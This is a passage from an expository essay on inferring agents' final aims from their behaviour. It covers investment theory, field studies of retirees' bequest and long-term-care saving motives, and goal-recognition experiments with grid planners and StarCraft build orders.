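| Years to the horizon | Holding with θ = 1/3 for final wealth, 2/3 for spending | Holding with θ = 2/3 for final wealth, 4/5 for spending |
|---|---|---|
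| 1 | 2.61 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 1.75 | 1.27 |
| 25 | 1.67 | 1.26 |
| 50 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 2.50 | 1.25 |

The second investor behaves as the earlier theory predicts. Someone with θ = 4/5 who cared only about spending would hold 1.25. The final aim adds 0.02 to that holding ten years before the end and 0.14 one year before.

The first investor's final aim affects the holding most when the horizon is very short or very long. Without that aim, the holding would be 1.5 at every horizon. The aim adds 0.17 at twenty-five years, 1.00 at a hundred and 1.48 at two hundred. This investor is so tolerant of risk to final wealth that, with two centuries of compounding ahead, it is worth setting aside almost all of today's money for the final date. An observer who saw the portfolio at a twenty-five-year horizon might conclude that the final aim's effect had nearly faded, even though it would dominate the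 portfolio at a much longer horizon.

Such investors are probably rare. In Bian and Zheng's model, the final aim can dominate a long plan only if θ for final wealth is at or below a threshold, which is 0.5 in these examples and always less than 1. Economists usually estimate risk aversion at 1 or more. For power-utility investors in that range, the portfolio approaches the one suited to their spending, whatever their final aim.

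### Recovering preferences from one record

Dybvig and Rogers (1997), in *Recovery of preferences from observed wealth in a single realization*, proved that an observer can infer an investor's preferences over final wealth from one record of the investor's wealth. The result holds in a model where the stock rises or falls by a fixed proportion in each period, and in another where prices move continuously. The record contains only one final wealth, while a utility assigns a value to every possible final wealth, but the investor's gains also show what would have happened to their wealth if the market had moved differently.

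In a simple example, an investor has wealth of 100 and two months left. There is no interest, and each month the stock has a 56 per cent chance of rising by 20 per cent and otherwise falls by 20 per cent. The stock rises in both months, and the observer records wealth of 100, 106 and 112.72.

1. Whatever the investor holds, a rise brings as much as a fall would cost. Present wealth is therefore halfway between the two possible wealths next month. A fall in the first month would have left 94.
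2. By the same reasoning, a rise followed by a fall would have left 99.28.
3. A fall followed by a rise leads to the same stock price as a rise followed by a fall, with the same probability. An optimal plan gives the same wealth in both cases, so this too is 99.28.
4. The 94 that the investor would have had after one fall must be halfway between 99.28 and the wealth after two falls, which is therefore 88.72.

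The observer now knows what the investor would have had in every outcome. The next task is to infer why the investor chose these amounts. An optimal plan provides less wealth in outcomes where wealth is expensive relative to their probability. The value of an extra unit of wealth in each outcome is proportional to the price of a claim that pays 1 there, divided by the outcome's probability:

| Outcome | Final wealth | Price of a claim | Probability | Relative value of an extra unit |
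|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two falls | 88.72 | 0.25 | 0.194 | 1.29 |
| One rise, one fall | 99.28 | 0.50 | 0.493 | 1.01 |
| Two rises | 112.72 | 0.25 | 0.314 | 0.80 |

The value of an extra unit falls by a factor of 1.273 from each row to the next. Subtracting 50 from each final wealth leaves 38.72, 49.28 and 62.72, which rise by the same factor. If the investor's utility is of the required-sum kind, the only combination that fits is therefore θ = 1 and a required sum F of 50.

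Small errors, however, can greatly change the inferred sum. If the observer had recorded the last wealth as 112.82 instead of 112.72, the inferred sum would have been 56. Real records contain much larger errors. Dybvig and Rogers also tested noisy data, and their numerical results suggest that a single noisy record of monthly observations over five years gives useful information about preferences. This is a weaker claim than exact recovery, and because it concerns preferences as a whole, it does not establish that an observer could find a particular required sum decades ahead.

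Stopping the record early also makes the final aim harder to infer. In the month-by-month model, an observer with five years of data learns what wealth would have been in 61 possible market positions. A forty-year plan has 481 possible final positions, and the observer cannot work out the wealth in all of them from the early record without assuming a form for the utility. When prices move continuously, an exact record of even a short stretch is enough in principle. Wealth before the horizon is an average over many possible futures, and averaging makes it depend so smoothly on the stock price that its pattern in one small price range determines its pattern at all prices. But to recover the final payoffs, the observer must undo the averaging, which enormously magnifies any error in the record.

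### What the observer must already know

The method requires complete markets, meaning that investors can use traded assets to build a claim on any outcome. If an investor has an uncertain salary that nobody can hedge, for example, present wealth no longer determines the missing branches. The observer also has to know the probabilities of market returns and assume that the investor believes them.

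Cuoco and Zapatero (1996), in *On the Recoverability of Preferences and Beliefs in Financial Models*, show that the inference depends heavily on this last assumption. If the investor cares only about wealth at one date and the observer doesn't know the investor's beliefs, almost any utility fits the observed choices, because some set of beliefs would make them optimal. In the two-month example, a second investor with θ = 1 and no required sum would choose exactly the same final wealths as the first if they thought the probability of two rises was 28 per cent and the probability of two falls was 22 per cent. An observer could not tell whether the first investor had a debt to repay or was just a little pessimistic about the stock.

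Inferring an investor's final aim from a portfolio is possible if the observer knows the investor's utility. *Recovering the payoff structure of a utility maximizing agent* considers an investor with inside information, whose different beliefs affect choices in the same way as a hidden payment at the horizon. It looks for conditions under which a single record of wealth reveals how that payment depends on the final state of the market. An observer who knows neither the beliefs nor the utility needs evidence from outside the portfolio. Seeing what the investor spends before the horizon would help somewhat, since Cuoco and Zapatero find that this spending restricts which pairs of beliefs and utilities fit the investor's choices.

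### Why market shocks help

In a world without risk, an observer would learn less from the same investor. Cox, Hobson and Obłój (2012), in *Utility theory front to back*, consider someone who lives on savings that earn no interest and always spends at a rate of 10 per cent of the remaining wealth a year. If the person starts with 100, spending is 10 a year at first and 3.7 a year after ten years. If they start with 200, the figures are 20 and 7.4.

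When the plan is optimal, an extra unit of spending is worth the same at every date. The observer therefore knows that an extra unit is worth the same to this person when spending 10 now as when spending 3.7 in ten years, and likewise for 20 now and 7.4 in ten years. But the person never trades spending in one plan against spending in the other, so the observer cannot tell how much less an extra unit is worth when starting wealth is 200. Any lower value fits the observed spending. Cox and colleagues construct utilities that all produce this spending, although with some of them the person becomes more willing to risk a given sum as wealth rises, and with others less willing.

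A risky asset forces the missing comparison. Someone who buys the stock accepts being poorer after a fall in exchange for being richer after a rise, and the size of the holding shows on what terms. Rearranging the formula for the constant share gives the investor's risk aversion at the current level of wealth:

risk aversion = (average extra return × wealth) / (volatility² × amount in the stock)

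Cox and colleagues prove that a plan for spending and investment at every date and level of wealth determines the utility, apart from changes that don't affect behaviour. A plan can come from a utility only if its spending and investment satisfy an equation that the economist Fischer Black found in 1968. For example, someone who always keeps 60 per cent in the stock must spend the same fraction of wealth when rich as when poor. An observer who finds otherwise should doubt that the person is optimising in the way the model assumes.

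The investor reaches only some of those levels of wealth along one market path. Dybvig and Rogers fill in the rest using prices and the assumption that the investor behaves optimally, so they can work with a single record.

Cao, Wu and Xu (2024), in *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, also treat as unknown how much weight a client gives to different dates, such as the years when a child goes to college. They want automated investment managers to use clients' past decisions to infer these weights and what else clients want. They give sufficient conditions under which a client's optimal plan identifies the utility of spending, the utility of final wealth and the weights on different dates together.

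In the example of the cats, an observer could offset a change in the terminal payoff with a change in the running payoff, because the running payoff could depend on where the cats were. Here, the client's running payoff can depend only on the date and on how much the client spends, not on how much the client has, so it cannot offset a change in the value of final wealth.

However, the identification result assumes that the observer knows the client's whole plan. Cao, Wu and Xu use a simpler model to infer preferences from data, with a known family of utilities, a constant discount rate and no final date. Their method chooses the preferences that make the observed decisions most likely, and they report promising results on two simulated investment problems. Because the simulated clients have no final date, the tests don't measure how well the method would find a final aim.

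### How both results can be true

The turnpike theorems describe how small the effect of a final need becomes, while Dybvig and Rogers describe what an observer can infer when even very small effects are measurable. An investor's response to a market shock shows how these results are related.

The earlier investor, with θ = 2.5, wealth of 100, 3 per cent interest and a required sum of 50 in forty years, holds 51.0 in the stock. Another investor with the same wealth, θ = 2.94 and no required sum also holds 51.0, so an observer who saw their portfolios only once could not tell them apart. If the stock price suddenly halves, both are left with wealth of 74.5, but the first then wants 35.7 in the stock and the second wants 38.0.

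The shock lets the observer separate the first investor's risk aversion from the amount set aside for the final sum. When the amount in the stock is plotted against wealth, the straight line through (100, 51.0) and (74.5, 35.7) has a slope of 0.6. This is the usual share, which gives the investor's risk aversion at high wealth. The line reaches zero at a wealth of 15.1, which is the amount set aside.

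The slope is much easier to measure than the point where the line reaches zero, because wealth of 15 is far from any wealth the observer has seen. If the observer overstates the second holding by 1, the estimated slope is 0.56, which is still fair, but the estimated amount set aside is 9 instead of 15. With the horizon a hundred years away, the true amount is 2.5, and the same error gives a slope of 0.57 and an amount of about −3. An observer with a noisy record can therefore learn a good deal about an investor's preferences but almost nothing about a distant required sum. More observations, or larger swings in the market, would reduce the error.

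As with the driver's exit, even an observer with an exact measurement cannot tell a smaller sum due sooner from a larger one due later. At 3 per cent interest, 15.1 could be growing towards 37 in thirty years, 50 in forty or 67 in fifty. The observer also could not tell what the money was for, since a house and a bequest that cost the same on the same date require the same bonds.

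## Savers: field data on retirement, care and inheritance

A retired widow has $200,000 in the bank and lives on less than her pension. She may worry about the cost of a long stay in a nursing home, or she may want to leave the money to her niece. Her bank balance looks the same either way. Like the planners' factories, money in the bank can serve nearly any goal, and economists have argued for decades about why households save.

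The planners knew the date of the horizon, but savers don't know when they will die. Lockwood (2018), in *Incidental Bequests and the Choice to Self-Insure Late-Life Risks*, uses a common formula in which each future year adds

(1 − δ) u(c) + δ v(b)

to a retiree's total payoff, after discounting and allowing for the chance of living that long. Here δ is the chance of dying in that year, u(c) is the value of consuming c, and v(b) is the value of leaving a bequest of b. Inheritance is a final aim, but it carries some weight in every year because death could come in any of them. That weight is tiny at 40 and considerable at 90, so a wish to leave money should influence behaviour more and more with age, without a sharply defined closing phase.

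### One dollar, two purposes

In *The Importance of Bequests and Life-Cycle Saving in Capital Accumulation*, Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2002) argued that nobody can divide a household's wealth into a part saved for emergencies and a part saved for heirs, because the same dollar pays for care if the saver falls ill and goes to the heirs otherwise. They compared savings to traveller's cheques, which people take on holiday just in case and usually bring home uncashed.

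The model household is young from 30 to 60 and old from 60 to 90, with an 18 per cent chance of dying between the two periods. Its income in old age may be 25 per cent above or below average, and it has a one-in-five chance of medical costs equal to 13 per cent of income. The bequest motive is deliberately strong. On its own, it would produce bequests of six times annual earnings.

| What the model includes | Saving rate when young | Saving rate when old |
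|---|---|---|
| Uncertain lifespan | 10.0% | −11.3% |
| Uncertain income and medical costs as well | 14.0% | −3.6% |
| A bequest motive as well | 15.2% | 0.6% |

The bequest motive adds only 1.2 percentage points to the saving rate of the young, and 4.2 points to that of the old. Households in the model save mainly in case they live long, earn little and fall ill. If all that happens they leave nothing, but in better outcomes their heirs get the unspent savings. An observer of a household in its forties would therefore have to detect a bequest motive from a difference of 1.2 per cent of income, and a slightly more cautious household with no interest in heirs could save just as much.

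Asking people why they save doesn't settle what their final goal is. In a 1998 survey of American households, close to half said leaving an inheritance was important or very important to them. But when they could list up to five reasons for saving, only 8 per cent mentioned their children or their estate. Dynan and colleagues think both answers can be sincere. A household may value a bequest and still say it saves for emergencies, because it would save nearly as much if it had no heirs.

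*The Joy of Giving or Assisted Living?* (Ameriks, Caplin and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a healthy 65-year-old American woman with an income of $25,000 and wealth of $80,000. Under the paper's model, if she spends $12,000 a year, it could mean either that she wants to leave a large bequest and has little fear of public nursing care, or that she dreads public care and has little interest in a bequest.

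The ambiguity is worst for people of middling wealth. In the same model, a woman with $475,000 and an income of $50,000 runs almost no risk of needing public care, so only a bequest motive can explain her spending just $30,000 a year. Very poor people cannot afford private care however much they save, so fear of public care gives them no reason to save.

Groups with different aims can also save at similar rates. The economist Michael Hurd found in 1987 that retired households with and without children run down their wealth at about the same pace. Many economists took this as evidence against bequest motives, since childless people presumably have less reason to leave money. But Ameriks and colleagues estimate that people without children are more averse to public care, possibly because they have no family to rely on. The two groups may therefore have different reasons for holding on to their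 wealth.

### Hypothetical choices

Ameriks and colleagues tried to separate the motives by asking people to choose between them. Their 2006 internet survey covered 938 Americans, most of them retired. They asked respondents to divide an imaginary $100,000 prize between two locked boxes. Money in the first box could be used only for private long-term care, at $50,000 a year, and money in the second would go to the respondent's heirs. A second version of the question raised the prize to $250,000.

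In another question, all respondents imagined the same situation, in which they were 85, had one year to live, needed care and had $200,000. They could pay $50,000 for private care and leave an inheritance of $150,000, or use Medicaid, the public programme for people with very few assets, and leave the full $200,000. Respondents were told that Medicaid care was worse on average. Eighty-three per cent chose private care, and the median respondent would have given up $50,000 to avoid Medicaid.

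The answers are informative because each dollar in them can serve only one of the two aims. The researchers combined the answers with data on actual spending for 268 single respondents and estimated each person's bequest motive on a numerical scale. In an illustrative case, a score of 30 means wanting to leave a bequest worth about 20 years of retirement spending.

With spending data alone, a bequest motive score at or near zero could explain the behaviour of more than 90 per cent of these people, and only five people's spending required a score above 40. With the survey answers included, more than a quarter scored above 40 and about a tenth above 90. The method gave a single best estimate for 238 of the 268. For the other 30, it narrowed the average range of possible scores from 74 points to 4.

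These are still answers to a questionnaire, and the respondents had nothing at stake. It is reassuring that people without children put an average of 68.5 per cent of the $100,000 prize into the care box, compared with 51.5 per cent for people with children. But the share that people put into the care box correlated at less than 0.3 with what they would pay to avoid Medicaid in the last year of life. Careful answers could also produce this low correlation. A rich person who can already afford care might put the whole prize into the box for heirs, yet pay for private care if they had only $200,000 left.

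### Insurance that people don't buy

An observer who cannot ask questions needs a real choice that sets one aim against the other. Lockwood used the choice of whether to buy long-term care insurance, which few American retirees do.

To see why this choice is informative, suppose a retiree has $100,000 and a one-in-five chance of a care bill of $80,000. Without insurance, the retiree must set aside $80,000 to be sure of paying the bill, which leaves $20,000 to spend. American policies pay out about 82 cents in benefits for each dollar of premiums, so full cover would cost about $19,500 and leave $80,500. Insurance would therefore let a retiree who cares only about their own spending spend about four times as much.

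Now suppose the retiree values a dollar left to heirs as much as a dollar spent. Without insurance, the retiree spends $20,000 and leaves $64,000 on average, a total of $84,000. With insurance, the total is $80,500, so the retiree is better off without it.

A bequest motive can raise saving while lowering the demand for insurance, whereas fear of care costs raises both. Most other possible explanations for a retiree's behaviour, such as patience or optimism about public cover, also push saving and insurance in the same direction. An observer who sees high saving with little insurance thus has evidence of a bequest motive that neither fact provides alone.

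Lockwood studied 3,386 single American retirees aged 65 or over, using a national survey that followed them from 1998 to 2008. He looked for the preferences that would make simulated retirees match the real ones in both wealth and insurance.

| | Share with long-term care insurance |
|---|---|
| Real retirees aged 70–79 | 5.6% |
| Model with a bequest motive | 4.3% |
| Model without one, fitted to wealth and insurance | 15.3% |
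| Model without one, fitted only to median wealth | 40.1% |

A model of retirees' saving can match median wealth about equally well with or without a bequest motive, as Dynan and colleagues would expect. Earlier researchers had also explained without a bequest motive why middle-class retirees buy little insurance against care costs. Lockwood found that no version of the model without a bequest motive could explain both the saving and the lack of insurance. People with no interest in heirs would have to be very afraid of care costs to save as much as real retirees do, and people that afraid would buy insurance.

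For example, a healthy 67-year-old woman with $200,000 and an income of $20,000 should be willing to pay about $97,700 just for the right to buy a policy, before any premiums, if she doesn't care about bequests and saves as much as people like her actually do. Without insurance, she would leave an average of $103,600 in bequests she doesn't value. If she has the bequest motive Lockwood estimates, someone would have to pay her $7,400 to take the policy.

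Life annuities provide a separate test, because Lockwood did not use them to fit the model. An annuity pays an income for life and nothing to heirs. The model with a bequest motive predicts that 6.1 per cent of retirees will own one, close to the 7.1 per cent who do. The model without a bequest motive, fitted to median wealth, predicts 33.8 per cent.

Lockwood also used wealth alone to test whether fear of care costs is the main reason retirees save, by comparing rich, middling and poor retirees. People in the middle have the most to fear from care costs, so if fear were the main reason, they would save more, relative to the rich and the poor, than they do. A version of the model without a bequest motive, fitted to wealth at the 75th percentile and the share of people with no wealth, overestimated median wealth by 41 per cent. But this comparison works only if people at different levels of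 wealth have similar preferences, so it cannot identify one household's aim.

A standard statistical test rejects even the preferred model at the 5 per cent level, though far less decisively than the version without a bequest motive. The data also do little to narrow down the retirees' other preferences, since risk aversion of 4.5 with strong impatience fits about as well as risk aversion of 2 with ordinary patience. The estimated bequest motive hardly changes between these two versions, which makes it more credible.

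### The age at which people claim a pension

Pashchenko and Porapakkarm (2025), in *Saving Motives over the Life-Cycle*, use the choice of when to claim the public pension, which nearly every American worker has to make. For men born between 1936 and 1938, the pension paid 80 per cent of the full amount to those who claimed at 62, 100 per cent at 65 and 132.5 per cent at 70. Waiting in effect buys an annuity. If the full pension is $15,000 a year, a man who waits from 62 to 63 gives up $12,000 and receives about $1,000 a year more for the rest of his life. He gains from waiting if he lives to 90, but if he dies at 70, his heirs would have been better off with the $12,000.

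Patient people and people with a strong bequest motive both save more, but those with a strong bequest motive claim retirement benefits earlier. Patient people claim later because they value the higher payments in the distant future. An observer can therefore tell the two groups apart by the age at which they claim, even if they have the same wealth.

Pashchenko and Porapakkarm fitted a model of men's adult lives to American data on wealth, work and benefit claiming. They then tested how much an observer could learn from wealth in old age alone. They treated the model's own wealth paths after age 70 as the truth, made the bequest motive slightly weaker or stronger, and adjusted the other preferences so that the model matched those paths again. In the table, the strength of the motive is the share of an extra dollar that a man would leave if he knew he would die within a year and already had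 enough for himself.

| Left to heirs from an extra dollar | Risk aversion that restores the match | Share claiming at 62 |
|---|---|---|
| 95 cents | 8.5 | 7% |
| 96 cents (their estimate) | 6.8 | 39% |
| 97 cents | 1.4 | 50% |

All three versions produce nearly the same wealth after 70, but they differ greatly in when men claim. Men's wealth at retirement is also too high in the first version and too low in the third. In reality, 41 per cent of men claimed at 62. The model was fitted partly to that figure, so the match with 39 per cent does not independently confirm the model.

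The inference also depends on what men believe. The model uses realistic survival chances for their age and health. A man who expects to die young, or doesn't know that his pension grows if he waits, would also claim at 62, whatever he wanted to leave his heirs.

### Assets that serve one aim better than another

All these methods look for a choice in which helping one aim means giving up something on another.

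| What the saver holds | If the saver needs care | If the saver stays well and lives long | If the saver dies early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money in the bank | Pays for care | Pays for living | Goes to heirs |
| Long-term care insurance | Pays for care | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |
| Life annuity or later pension | Pays its usual income | Pays for living | Pays nothing |
| Locked box for heirs | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Goes to heirs |

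The other assets in the table are better evidence of an aim than a large bank balance, because each is of little use in at least one case. *Why Do Retired Households Draw Down Their Wealth So Slowly?* (French, Jones and McGee, 2023) reports that most attempts to separate the motives use other data as well as wealth. The paper also adds another motive, the wish to stay in one's own home. Like a large bank balance, a house is weak evidence of its owner's final aim, because it provides somewhere to live now and something to leave later.

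An observer can therefore usually learn more from the mix of assets than from the total, as with the planners' steel and machines. But real assets have drawbacks unrelated to the owner's aims, and economists disagree about how much these drawbacks matter.

### How strong the bequest motive is

French and colleagues conclude that savers have all the proposed motives, but that researchers disagree about how much each one matters. At one end of the range of estimates, Pashchenko and Porapakkarm attribute 70 per cent of men's wealth at ages 65 to 69 to the bequest motive, 24 per cent to uncertain earnings, 5 per cent to retirement and 1 per cent to uncertain medical costs.

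In *Long-Term-Care Utility and Late-in-Life Saving* (2020), Ameriks, Briggs and colleagues give care a much larger role. They surveyed 1,241 single clients of the investment company Vanguard, aged 55 or over, with median financial wealth of about $528,000. Like the 2007 survey, theirs combined data on real wealth with answers about hypothetical choices. They found that, at any level of spending, people value an extra dollar more when they need care than as a bequest. In their simulations, the two motives contribute about equally to saving late in life.

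Researchers disagree partly because they interpret low insurance purchases differently. Lockwood takes them as a sign that people don't mind leaving their unspent savings to heirs. The Vanguard study suggests that people may want care cover badly and still refuse the poor policies on sale. Lockwood calculated that, to explain his data without a bequest motive, insurers would have to charge $1.67 on top of each dollar of benefits, instead of the actual 22 cents. Alternatively, buyers would have to expect a chance of more than 75 per cent that the policy would vanish after years of premiums, just before the benefits began. He also refitted the model as if 15 per cent of retirees owned insurance, and the estimated bequest motive barely changed.

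These checks make it unlikely that bad policies explain everything. They don't show how much people value spending on care, and the two models differ on this. In Lockwood's model, retirees face a bill for care and value other consumption in the usual way. In the Vanguard study, people choose how much to spend on care and value that spending according to a separate formula, so they have a reason to save for good care even if they could already afford the minimum.

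The share of wealth due to one motive is also not well defined when the same dollar serves two. Suppose a retiree keeps $100 for both care and heirs, but would keep the same $100 for either reason alone. Removing either motive alone changes nothing and removing both eliminates the whole $100, so a researcher who removes them one at a time will credit all of it to the one removed second. Pashchenko and Porapakkarm therefore remove the motives in every possible order and average the results, which in this example would give each motive $50. Dynan and colleagues added the bequest motive last, so they credited it only with the saving that nothing else could explain. This explains only part of the gap between their small effect and the 70 per cent, because in Pashchenko and Porapakkarm's model wealth falls substantially even when only the bequest motive is removed.

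The shares also change with public policy, even when preferences stay the same. In Pashchenko and Porapakkarm's model, removing the public pension lowers the bequest motive's share from 70 to 34 per cent and raises the retirement motive's share from 5 to 45 per cent. With no health insurance and almost no public safety net, uncertain medical costs account for 52 per cent. An observer who inferred people's values from these shares would wrongly conclude that they had come to care less about leaving bequests.

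Horioka and Ventura (2025), in *An Innovative Method for Imputing Household Saving for Individual Motives*, found that even the ranking of saving motives depends on the measure. They used a 2017 survey of 27,681 households in 20 European countries. For each motive, they estimated how much higher the ratio of financial wealth to income was for households that named the motive than for those that didn't. They multiplied this difference by the share of households that named the motive and scaled the results to add up to 100 per cent. They repeated the calculation for 18 countries using the growth of financial assets since 2014.

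| Motive | Households naming it | Share of financial wealth | Share of growth in financial assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected events | 62.5% | 7.9% | 30.4% |
| Retirement | 48.1% | 50.3% | 31.5% |
| Travel and holidays | 26.1% | 3.3% | 14.3% |
| Support for children and grandchildren | 24.9% | 9.2% | 10.3% |
| Bequests | 12.7% | 11.2% | 0.8% |

Bequests rank last of these five by number of households and by recent growth, but second by wealth. Horioka and Ventura explain that people save for distant aims over many years, so these aims account for a larger share of accumulated wealth than of new saving. An observer who saw only a few years of saving could easily miss a bequest motive.

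Their method assigns every euro to a single motive, which Dynan and colleagues consider impossible. It also compares different households, and those that name retirement may be richer for other reasons. Only households that had saved in the past year answered the question about motives, which excluded nearly half the sample. The shares are also unstable, since retirement's share of wealth rose above 80 per cent when Horioka and Ventura repeated the exercise with 2021 data.

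### How far ahead of the end

Most of this evidence comes from late in life. The median respondent to the 2007 survey was 64, and Lockwood's retirees were at least 65. Buyers of individual long-term care policies are 67 on average, and people claim their public pensions between 62 and 70. In Lockwood's figures, women of 65 can expect to live another 16 to 21 years, depending on income, and men another 10 to 14. These choices can therefore reveal something about a final aim one or two decades before death, but only after most of a working life has passed.

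Pashchenko and Porapakkarm use data from earlier ages. In their model, the bequest motive accounts for more than half of average wealth from about age 50. But they infer this by fitting one set of preferences to the whole population's behaviour, including its behaviour in old age. Lockwood and the Vanguard study also estimate a single set of preferences for everyone. They can show that a typical saver probably has a bequest motive, but not which savers have one. Of these studies, only the 2007 survey estimated the motive for each person, and it needed the hypothetical questions to do so.

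None of these studies tests whether households stay near a turnpike, and all the model-based estimates also assume that people plan optimally. The 2007 survey gives some idea of how often that assumption fails. Of its 498 single respondents, 104 spent more than the model could explain even with no bequest motive and no fear of public care, and another 26 spent less than it could explain with both set to their maximum. Ameriks and colleagues left these 130 people out of their estimates. Since no combination of the two aims fits the spending of about a quarter of the sample, the model may fit some of the others only by chance.

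## Tests with planning programs, game players and AI agents

In tests with simulated agents, the researcher chooses the goal, hides it from the observer and can score every guess. Economists who study savers can't check their answers this way, because nobody knows what the savers really wanted the money for. Most of the simulated agents, however, are only trying to reach a location. They don't spend years building up resources that would serve any goal, so the tests give only indirect evidence about inferring goals near a turnpike.

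### How long a plan can hide its goal

A planning program looks for an optimal sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. In 2014 Keren, Gal and Karpas proposed worst-case distinctiveness, a measure of how long an agent following such a plan can act before an observer can tell its goal. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo, 2024) defines it for two goals as the length of the longest opening sequence of actions that an optimal plan for one goal shares with an optimal plan for the other. With more than two goals, it is the largest value for any pair.

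Their example is a five-by-five grid. A robot starts in the middle of the bottom row and moves one square at a time. Its goal is either the top left or the top right corner, each six moves away, four up and two sideways. If the robot goes up first, the observer can't tell which corner it is heading for until the fifth move, which has to be left or right. The worst-case distinctiveness is therefore 4.

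This is the worst case for the observer, and a typical case is much better. Each corner has 15 shortest routes, because the two sideways moves can come anywhere among the six moves, and only one of those routes puts both sideways moves at the end. A robot that picked a shortest route at random would make an average of 1.3 upward moves before its first sideways move revealed which corner it was heading for.

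An observer who controls the environment can also redesign it. Blocking the single move from the starting square to the one above forces the robot to go left or right at once, which reduces the worst-case distinctiveness to 0. The robot still needs only six moves. Redesign can also keep a goal hidden for longer. Blocking four moves, for example every entrance to the top row except the middle one, ensures that no shortest route reveals the corner before the fifth move. Pozanco and colleagues wrote a program that searches for the smallest set of moves to block. To save time, it first works out the agent's good plans and then considers only the moves in them.

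These figures assume that the robot wastes no moves. Like the careless driver, a robot that accepts a slightly longer route can hide its goal for longer. If it takes eight moves instead of six, it can go left, up three times, right and up again, which puts it in the middle of the top row after six moves, with both corners still two moves away. The worst-case distinctiveness rises to 6, and blocking the move straight up from the start no longer helps, because this route doesn't use it.

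In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) look for redesigns that work with imperfect agents. They train a neural network to predict the worst-case distinctiveness from a map and a model of the agent's behaviour, and use its predictions to choose which squares to block or unblock. The behaviour model can describe an agent that gives too much weight to immediate rewards, or it can be based on records of human choices. They report that their redesigned environments also made it easier to infer the goals of real people.

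They also apply the method to a cooking game, Overcooked-AI, in which the goal is a recipe and the designer can move ingredients and equipment. The cook has to collect ingredients first, just as the planners had to build factories first. If one soup needs one onion and two tomatoes and the other needs two onions and one tomato, the cook can fetch one of each without revealing the recipe. But this phase ends after a few ingredients, and ingredients cannot be used to produce more ingredients.

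The robot on the grid has no accumulation phase. It hides its goal by choosing among equally good routes, so it could turn sideways on the first move without losing anything. The shipbuilder would lose a great deal by setting steel aside early, so an observer would need a different kind of redesign, one that makes the resources less interchangeable. The locked boxes in the 2007 survey of savers made money less interchangeable.

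### Opening moves in StarCraft

StarCraft, a strategy game released by Blizzard Entertainment in 1998, is much closer to the example of ships and houses. Each player trains workers to gather resources, spends them on buildings and uses the buildings to produce an army. Many buildings and units become available only after others, so players have to specialise. A player who wants an early air force must at some point put up different buildings from one who wants a second base. Players call this sequence of investments a build order.

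Weber and Mateas (2009), in *A Data Mining Approach to Strategy Prediction*, collected recordings of 5,493 one-on-one games between professionals and top-ranked amateurs. For each player, they noted when every type of unit, building and upgrade first appeared. They sorted the players of each of the game's three races into six strategies, using rules about which advanced buildings a player built first. They then tested whether learning programs could identify a player's strategy from only the first few minutes of a game.

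The most precise program was right 69 per cent of the time after five minutes, and the most precise after ten minutes was right 91 per cent of the time. How impressive this is depends on the races involved, because in some pairings most players choose the same strategy:

| Player's race and opponent's race | Share using the most common strategy | Best precision at 5 minutes | Best precision at 10 minutes |
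|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss against Protoss | 27% | 49% | 86% |
| Protoss against Terran | 32% | 68% | 94% |
| Protoss against Zerg | 46% | 66% | 87% |
| Zerg against Zerg | over 70% | 84% | 95% |

An observer could match the second column by always naming the most common strategy. The five-minute figure for Zerg against Zerg is the highest in the table, but it is the smallest improvement over that guess.

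For the first eight minutes of a game, the learning programs recognised strategies better than the rules that defined them. The rules work only once the player has built the defining building, so the programs were recognising some strategies in advance. They could also predict the timing of certain investments. One program predicted when a Zerg player facing a Terran would build a hive, which unlocks the most advanced units, with an average error of 39 seconds. Always guessing the average time gave an error of 4 minutes 40 seconds. But no program could predict to within two and a half minutes when players would buy an upgrade that makes basic soldiers faster, because they usually buy it in response to an aggressive opponent.

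The study also gives some evidence on whether an observer learns more from what a player invests in or from how quickly the player does so. One program, the state lattice, used only the order in which a player acquired new types of buildings and units. It scored 56 per cent at five minutes and 58 per cent at ten, while the programs that also used the times scored 69 and 91 per cent. Timing therefore probably adds a good deal, although the programs also differed in learning method. Timing measures gathering speed only indirectly, since the recordings contain each player's commands but not the resources the player held.

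Cho, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Investigation of the Effect of "Fog of War"*, tested how much accuracy depends on what the observer can see. In a real game, players see only the areas around their own units and have to send scouts to find out what the opponent is building. Cho and colleagues replayed recordings with and without this restriction. They used only games between Protoss players and sorted the build orders into three strategies. The table gives the accuracy of their best program after 250 and 500 seconds.

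| Whose strategy the program predicted | Always naming the most common strategy | Full view, 250 s | Full view, 500 s | Restricted view, 250 s | Restricted view, 500 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans playing humans (369 games) | 48.2% | 68.1% | 90.9% | 56.4% | 67.4% |
| Programs playing programs (178 games) | 63.3% | 82.0% | 91.2% | 67.1% | 72.8% |
| Humans playing the program Xelnaga (49 games) | 76.7% | 69.8% | 76.7% | 72.1% | 72.1% |

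In games between humans, the observer's accuracy with a full view began to rise only after about 100 seconds and levelled off near 90 per cent at about 350 seconds, so players with different strategies opened the game in much the same way for the first minute and a half. With the restricted view, the observer was about as accurate at 500 seconds as at 250 seconds with a full view. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) lists hidden information among the reasons the game's sequel remains hard to model.

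When humans played Xelnaga, the program's predictions were never more accurate than guessing the most common strategy. Xelnaga always used the same build order and didn't try to hide it, so human players scouted it and switched to the strategy that beats it. An observer could not have inferred the players' eventual strategy from their opening moves, because they had not yet chosen it. The percentages are rough because there were only 49 games, but the problem would affect any agent that waits for information before choosing a goal.

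StarCraft players share an accumulation phase, unlike the agents in most of the other tests, but they also share a final goal, since they all want to win. The programs predicted which route to victory a player would take, and players commit to a route within minutes. These studies are good evidence that the order and timing of investments can reveal a specialised plan before the player makes the investment that defines it. They don't test whether an observer could identify a player who wanted something other than victory. Players also have a reason to mislead their opponents, and Weber and Mateas mention that some hide buildings for this purpose.

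Later researchers needed less information about the player. *A Bayesian Model for Plan Recognition in RTS Games applied to StarCraft* (2011) learned typical build orders directly from recordings, without rules for naming strategies. According to *Learning Macromanagement in StarCraft from Replays using Deep Learning* (2017), a model of this kind worked well even when up to 30 per cent of the opponent's buildings were unknown, but nobody had yet shown that such predictions helped a program to play. *TacticCraft* (2025) extracted build orders from about 50,000 Zerg-against-Zerg games of StarCraft II to help adapt a program's tactics. Weber and Mateas had 1,010 games of that pairing, so researchers could use the larger set to measure much more precisely when the openings diverge.

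### Destinations inferred from part of a route

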